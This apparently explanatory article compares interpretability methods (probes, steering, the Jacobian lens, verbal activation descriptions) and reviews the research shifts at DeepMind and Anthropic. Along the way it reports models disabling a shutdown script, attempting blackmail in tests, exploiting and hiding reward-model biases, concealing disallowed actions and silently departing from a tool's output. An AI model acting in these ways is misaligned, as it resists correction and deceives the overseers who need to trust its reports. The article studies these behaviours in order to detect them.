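Adding more prompts of the same kind helps less than adding different kinds. If an explanation correctly predicts the model's behavior on all of 200 random prompts, it probably fails on fewer than 1.5% of prompts like those (with 95% confidence). That figure doesn't apply to prompts with another template, rarer words or different labels.

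For a new model, researchers need to repeat the causal experiments. Checking the same head numbers would miss a mechanism that had moved, and finding heads with a familiar attention pattern wouldn't show how much they contribute. A stronger test is to study several model sizes, predict the effect of an ablation in the next size up, and then run the ablation. Removing the induction heads reduced two models to chance but not the model with 3 billion weights, so a prediction based on the first two would have failed.

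Testing whether a circuit generalizes is easiest for tasks with known answers and obvious ways to vary the prompts. Nobody has a similarly clear list of the ways deceptive behaviour might vary, and the studies of transfer described here concern names, copying, arithmetic, facts and images. A proposed circuit for deception could therefore pass every test researchers thought of and still fail to explain the most important cases.

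## What probes, steering and other methods add

A company that wants to detect when users ask its chatbot for help with a crime needs an answer for every message almost immediately. An attribution graph usually takes a trained person one to two hours and covers one token on one prompt. The company also has little use for the graph's extra detail about how the model recognises a harmful request, since it only wants to know whether the model has recognised one.

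The basic argument against relying only on circuits is that many useful questions are about what a model represents, or what it would do if it represented something else. Researchers can often answer these questions without tracing the computation. The table lists five methods they can try.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from examples with and without some property | A score for each new activation | Can the property be read from the activations? |
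| Steering vector | Two contrasting sets of prompts | A change in behaviour | What does the model do when a representation is stronger or weaker? |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes before it answers | An account in words | Which considerations did the model write down? |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of words | Which words does this activation make the model more likely to say, now or later? |
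| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | What might this activation represent? |

### Probes

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples. If w · h + b is 2 for a new message, the probe gives an 88% chance that the message has the property. Running a probe takes so little computation that a developer can do it on every token.

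A probe can score well by detecting something other than what it was trained to find. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. Their harmful and harmless examples came from datasets with different formatting, including prompts that ended in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by detecting brackets.

They removed these differences and then compared plain linear probes with probes limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder to help on new kinds of data. A plain probe can use every entry of the activation, including many that match the labels by accident, and limiting it to a few interpretable features should make such mistakes less likely.

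The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The test on new data used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as asking for synonyms.

Plain probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and new data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse on new data when Smith and colleagues gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

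The autoencoder helped find the formatting differences. Removing these differences may have helped the plain probes, which could otherwise have relied on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can find such problems too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results.

Plain probes don't always transfer this well. When other researchers tried to detect whether a question was answerable, plain probes beat autoencoder features on familiar datasets, but both gave inconsistent results on unfamiliar ones.

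### What the comparison tested

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the DeepMind experiment was a weak test of autoencoders because it also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. Marks adds that a probe used only as a classifier isn't really interpretability, so its success suggests that such tasks need less interpretability of any kind. Nanda replied that if autoencoders are justified by their practical use, they should work on harmful intent. He thought the size of the performance gap showed that they had failed to find the right concept.

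Someone who has good labelled examples of a known property should start with a plain probe. Marks is more interested in cases where nobody can get such examples. Suppose a classifier identifies people's occupations from short biographies, but all the nurses in the training data are women and all the professors are men. A probe can't learn from these labels to ignore gender, but a person who can interpret the features could remove the ones about gender by hand.

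An example closer to safety is distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer the user believes. If the two answers agree in all the available data, a probe can't learn the difference. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well for the biographies, which made the result on that task less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubts that developers will often lack data that separates the two possibilities if they put serious effort into collecting it.

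### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector, researchers usually subtract one average activation from another:

v = (average h on prompts with the property) − (average h on matched prompts without it)

They then replace h with h + αv while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it.

The best direction for reading a property may be a bad one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is how technical a message is, plus 1 if the message is harmful or minus 1 if it is harmless. The second is only how technical the message is. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). If harmful and harmless messages are equally technical on average, the difference between their average activations is (2, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second entry, and so changes how technical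 the message seems. A commenter in the same discussion reports that probe directions failed for steering in earlier experiments, while differences between averages worked well for both reading and steering.

The best-known practical success is the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, in which steering made the model stop acting as if it were being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Autoencoder features did not work better than this simple method.

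The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering only partly solved the problem, so the true rate on these tests could be higher. But a large enough change to the activations can disturb unrelated behaviour and produce misconduct the model would not otherwise show. Subtracting a random vector of the same size is a useful control for this.

Hendrycks argued that neural networks are too complex to explain part by part, and he wants researchers to begin with high-level representations instead. He helped develop representation engineering, in which researchers show a model contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that distinguishes them. They can then monitor or change the pattern without knowing what any single neuron does.

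The results for probes and steering support Hendrycks's view that these methods are useful, but they are weaker evidence that a high-level direction represents the concept it is labelled with. Smith and colleagues point out that their successful probe may have combined many concepts, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Similarly, a direction labelled "honesty" might partly represent a formal or cautious style, and could then fail to detect a confident lie in formal prose.

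### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it without access to activations. Nanda's team read this reasoning to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down after it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script first, even when it had been asked to allow the shutdown.

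Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. That compliance is stronger evidence of confusion than the written reasoning, because changing the prompt tested that explanation.

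Written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had partly estimated the sum. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for reading activations, though not necessarily for tracing circuits.

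### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the model's output table, as if that layer were the last. It works badly in early layers, which represent things differently from the final one. The Jacobian lens adds a matrix that translates between them:

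Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

word scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l would change the final layer at the same or a later position. Researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. U is the output table, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. A word scores highly if the activation would tend to make the model output it across many contexts, even if the model isn't about to output it in this one.

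In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" later still. The model's output contained only the sentence.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change which one it named. The part of a concept's representation that the lens can express accounted for about 6–7% of the representation's variation. Swapping that part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

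The researchers also used the lens to test again whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it recognises evaluations. In the test scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). This result supports the steering experiment's conclusion, using directions found in a different way. It also shows that the model had other reasons to behave well, since it still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs and often gave ethical reasons.

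The lens can show only single tokens. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear on its list, but the list doesn't show how the model relates them. Results from about the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey traced some of the noise to positions in the text with erratic derivatives. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices, giving little weight to those from the bad clusters.

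The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage about past events, it used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. The researchers suspect that a model could carry out a well-practised bad behaviour in the same automatic way. The absence of "deception" from the lens is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

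### Models that describe activations in words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces

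loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The descriptions therefore have to carry information about the activation. The trained versions recover 60–80% of the variation in activations. This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model and then penalise V for drifting too far from normal text.

The method is most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to look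 for a belief about the user's native language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions indicated awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. They also indicated it in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. But on a blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model knows it is being tested.

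Descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't directly check claims about the model's internal reasoning. Because V is a capable language model, it may infer something from an activation that the original model never computed.

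The method needs a lot of compute, which limits how widely developers can use it. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. The main stage of training the method for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### A hidden-goal audit that compared methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared several tools on a version of the hidden-goal experiment that Nanda cited in reply to Hendrycks. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

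An AI agent had to find the root cause of a model's odd habits. The cause was that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The agent could always talk to the model, but the researchers varied the agent's other tools and how much of the training data it could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding a sparse autoencoder | Adding verbal descriptions |
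|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | The agent could find the root cause |
| Early training data only | No reliable help | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |
| All training data | No reliable help | The agent succeeded more often |

The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Neither tool had been trained on the invented documents, but the describing model had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so inherited its knowledge. The advantage is fair, since an auditor with a real model's weights could start from a copy too. In an earlier version of the audit, agents succeeded with an autoencoder that had been trained on the invented documents.

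A plain search was often enough. Agents with only the early data did better than agents with everything, who assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Marks had already noted that searching the training data by meaning worked well in the original experiment.

The audit covered one deliberately altered model, and the descriptions didn't help the agent find more of the model's odd habits. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from about two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which the old rules had undervalued, but the change may have favoured the new method.

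### Why two leading teams changed direction

In their December 2025 post, Nanda and his colleagues said they had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering because progress had been slow and the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. They don't rule out that it could succeed with more time.

They were also dissatisfied with how they had measured progress. The team spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders for a given number of active features. The error fell, but the researchers couldn't say how low it had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

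The team now checks its research against what it calls proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for more important future ones. One example is extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team learned more about autoencoders from the harmful-intent comparison than from the reconstruction scores. It acknowledges that proxies can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

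Their other main recommendation is to try simple methods first, spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before building anything complicated. They would still use a complex method, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, if it did better on a task that matters. They also kept autoencoders as a tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of how neural networks work, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises monitoring misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

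Nanda's team put more weight on disappointing results, while Lindsey emphasises new demands. Developers need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These decisions are good evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon. They don't show that complete understanding is impossible, and others, including Gao, still defend trying to reach it.

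### What practical targets may crowd out

One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that planning research around its expected impact draws people away from important discoveries. The commenter says Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and would have done worse if they had considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from smaller improvements.

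Nanda's team accepts part of the criticism. They agree that the most valuable results may come from open-ended exploration and that some researchers should pursue it, though they disagree about how many. But they think researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They advise exploring for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with a real task. According to the same post, Lindsey uses practical tasks as a final check but doesn't find them very helpful during the research.

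Basic research seems worth protecting because newer tools draw on it. The Jacobian lens treats a network as approximately linear, and its developers trace this approach partly to 2021 work on transformer circuits by Elhage and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer for their audit because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. If everyone worked only on immediate problems, the harm might not be visible until researchers ran out of older ideas to apply.

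### How circuits and simpler methods can check each other

Circuit methods can test a claim that a simpler method has suggested. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Verbal descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then returned to its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended to this early answer more strongly than to the tool's output.

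Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish whether the model intended to mislead the user.

Circuit research can also show where to intervene. Circuit tracing had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme at the line break in a couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the activation at that line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used R to turn the edited text into a new activation. Substituting this activation in Haiku, at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". In Opus 4.6, where nobody had traced the circuit, the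 same replacement had no effect. Steering with the difference between the edited and original versions worked only about half the time.

Some information may be inaccessible to any method that relies on words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

Simpler methods can check circuits on far more inputs than a person could trace. If a proposed circuit requires the model to estimate the size of a sum at a certain layer, researchers can train a linear probe for that estimate and run it on thousands of sums. If the probe fails on some of them, either the circuit doesn't apply there or the model stores the estimate in a form the probe can't read. Steering can then test whether changing the estimate changes the answer as the circuit predicts.

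Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they are applied to the same activation. A probe, the Jacobian lens and a verbal description could all indicate deception because the conversation is about a liar, even if the model is being honest. Tracing what produced the signal and which later parts of the model use it can help distinguish a model that is reading about deception from one that is planning it.
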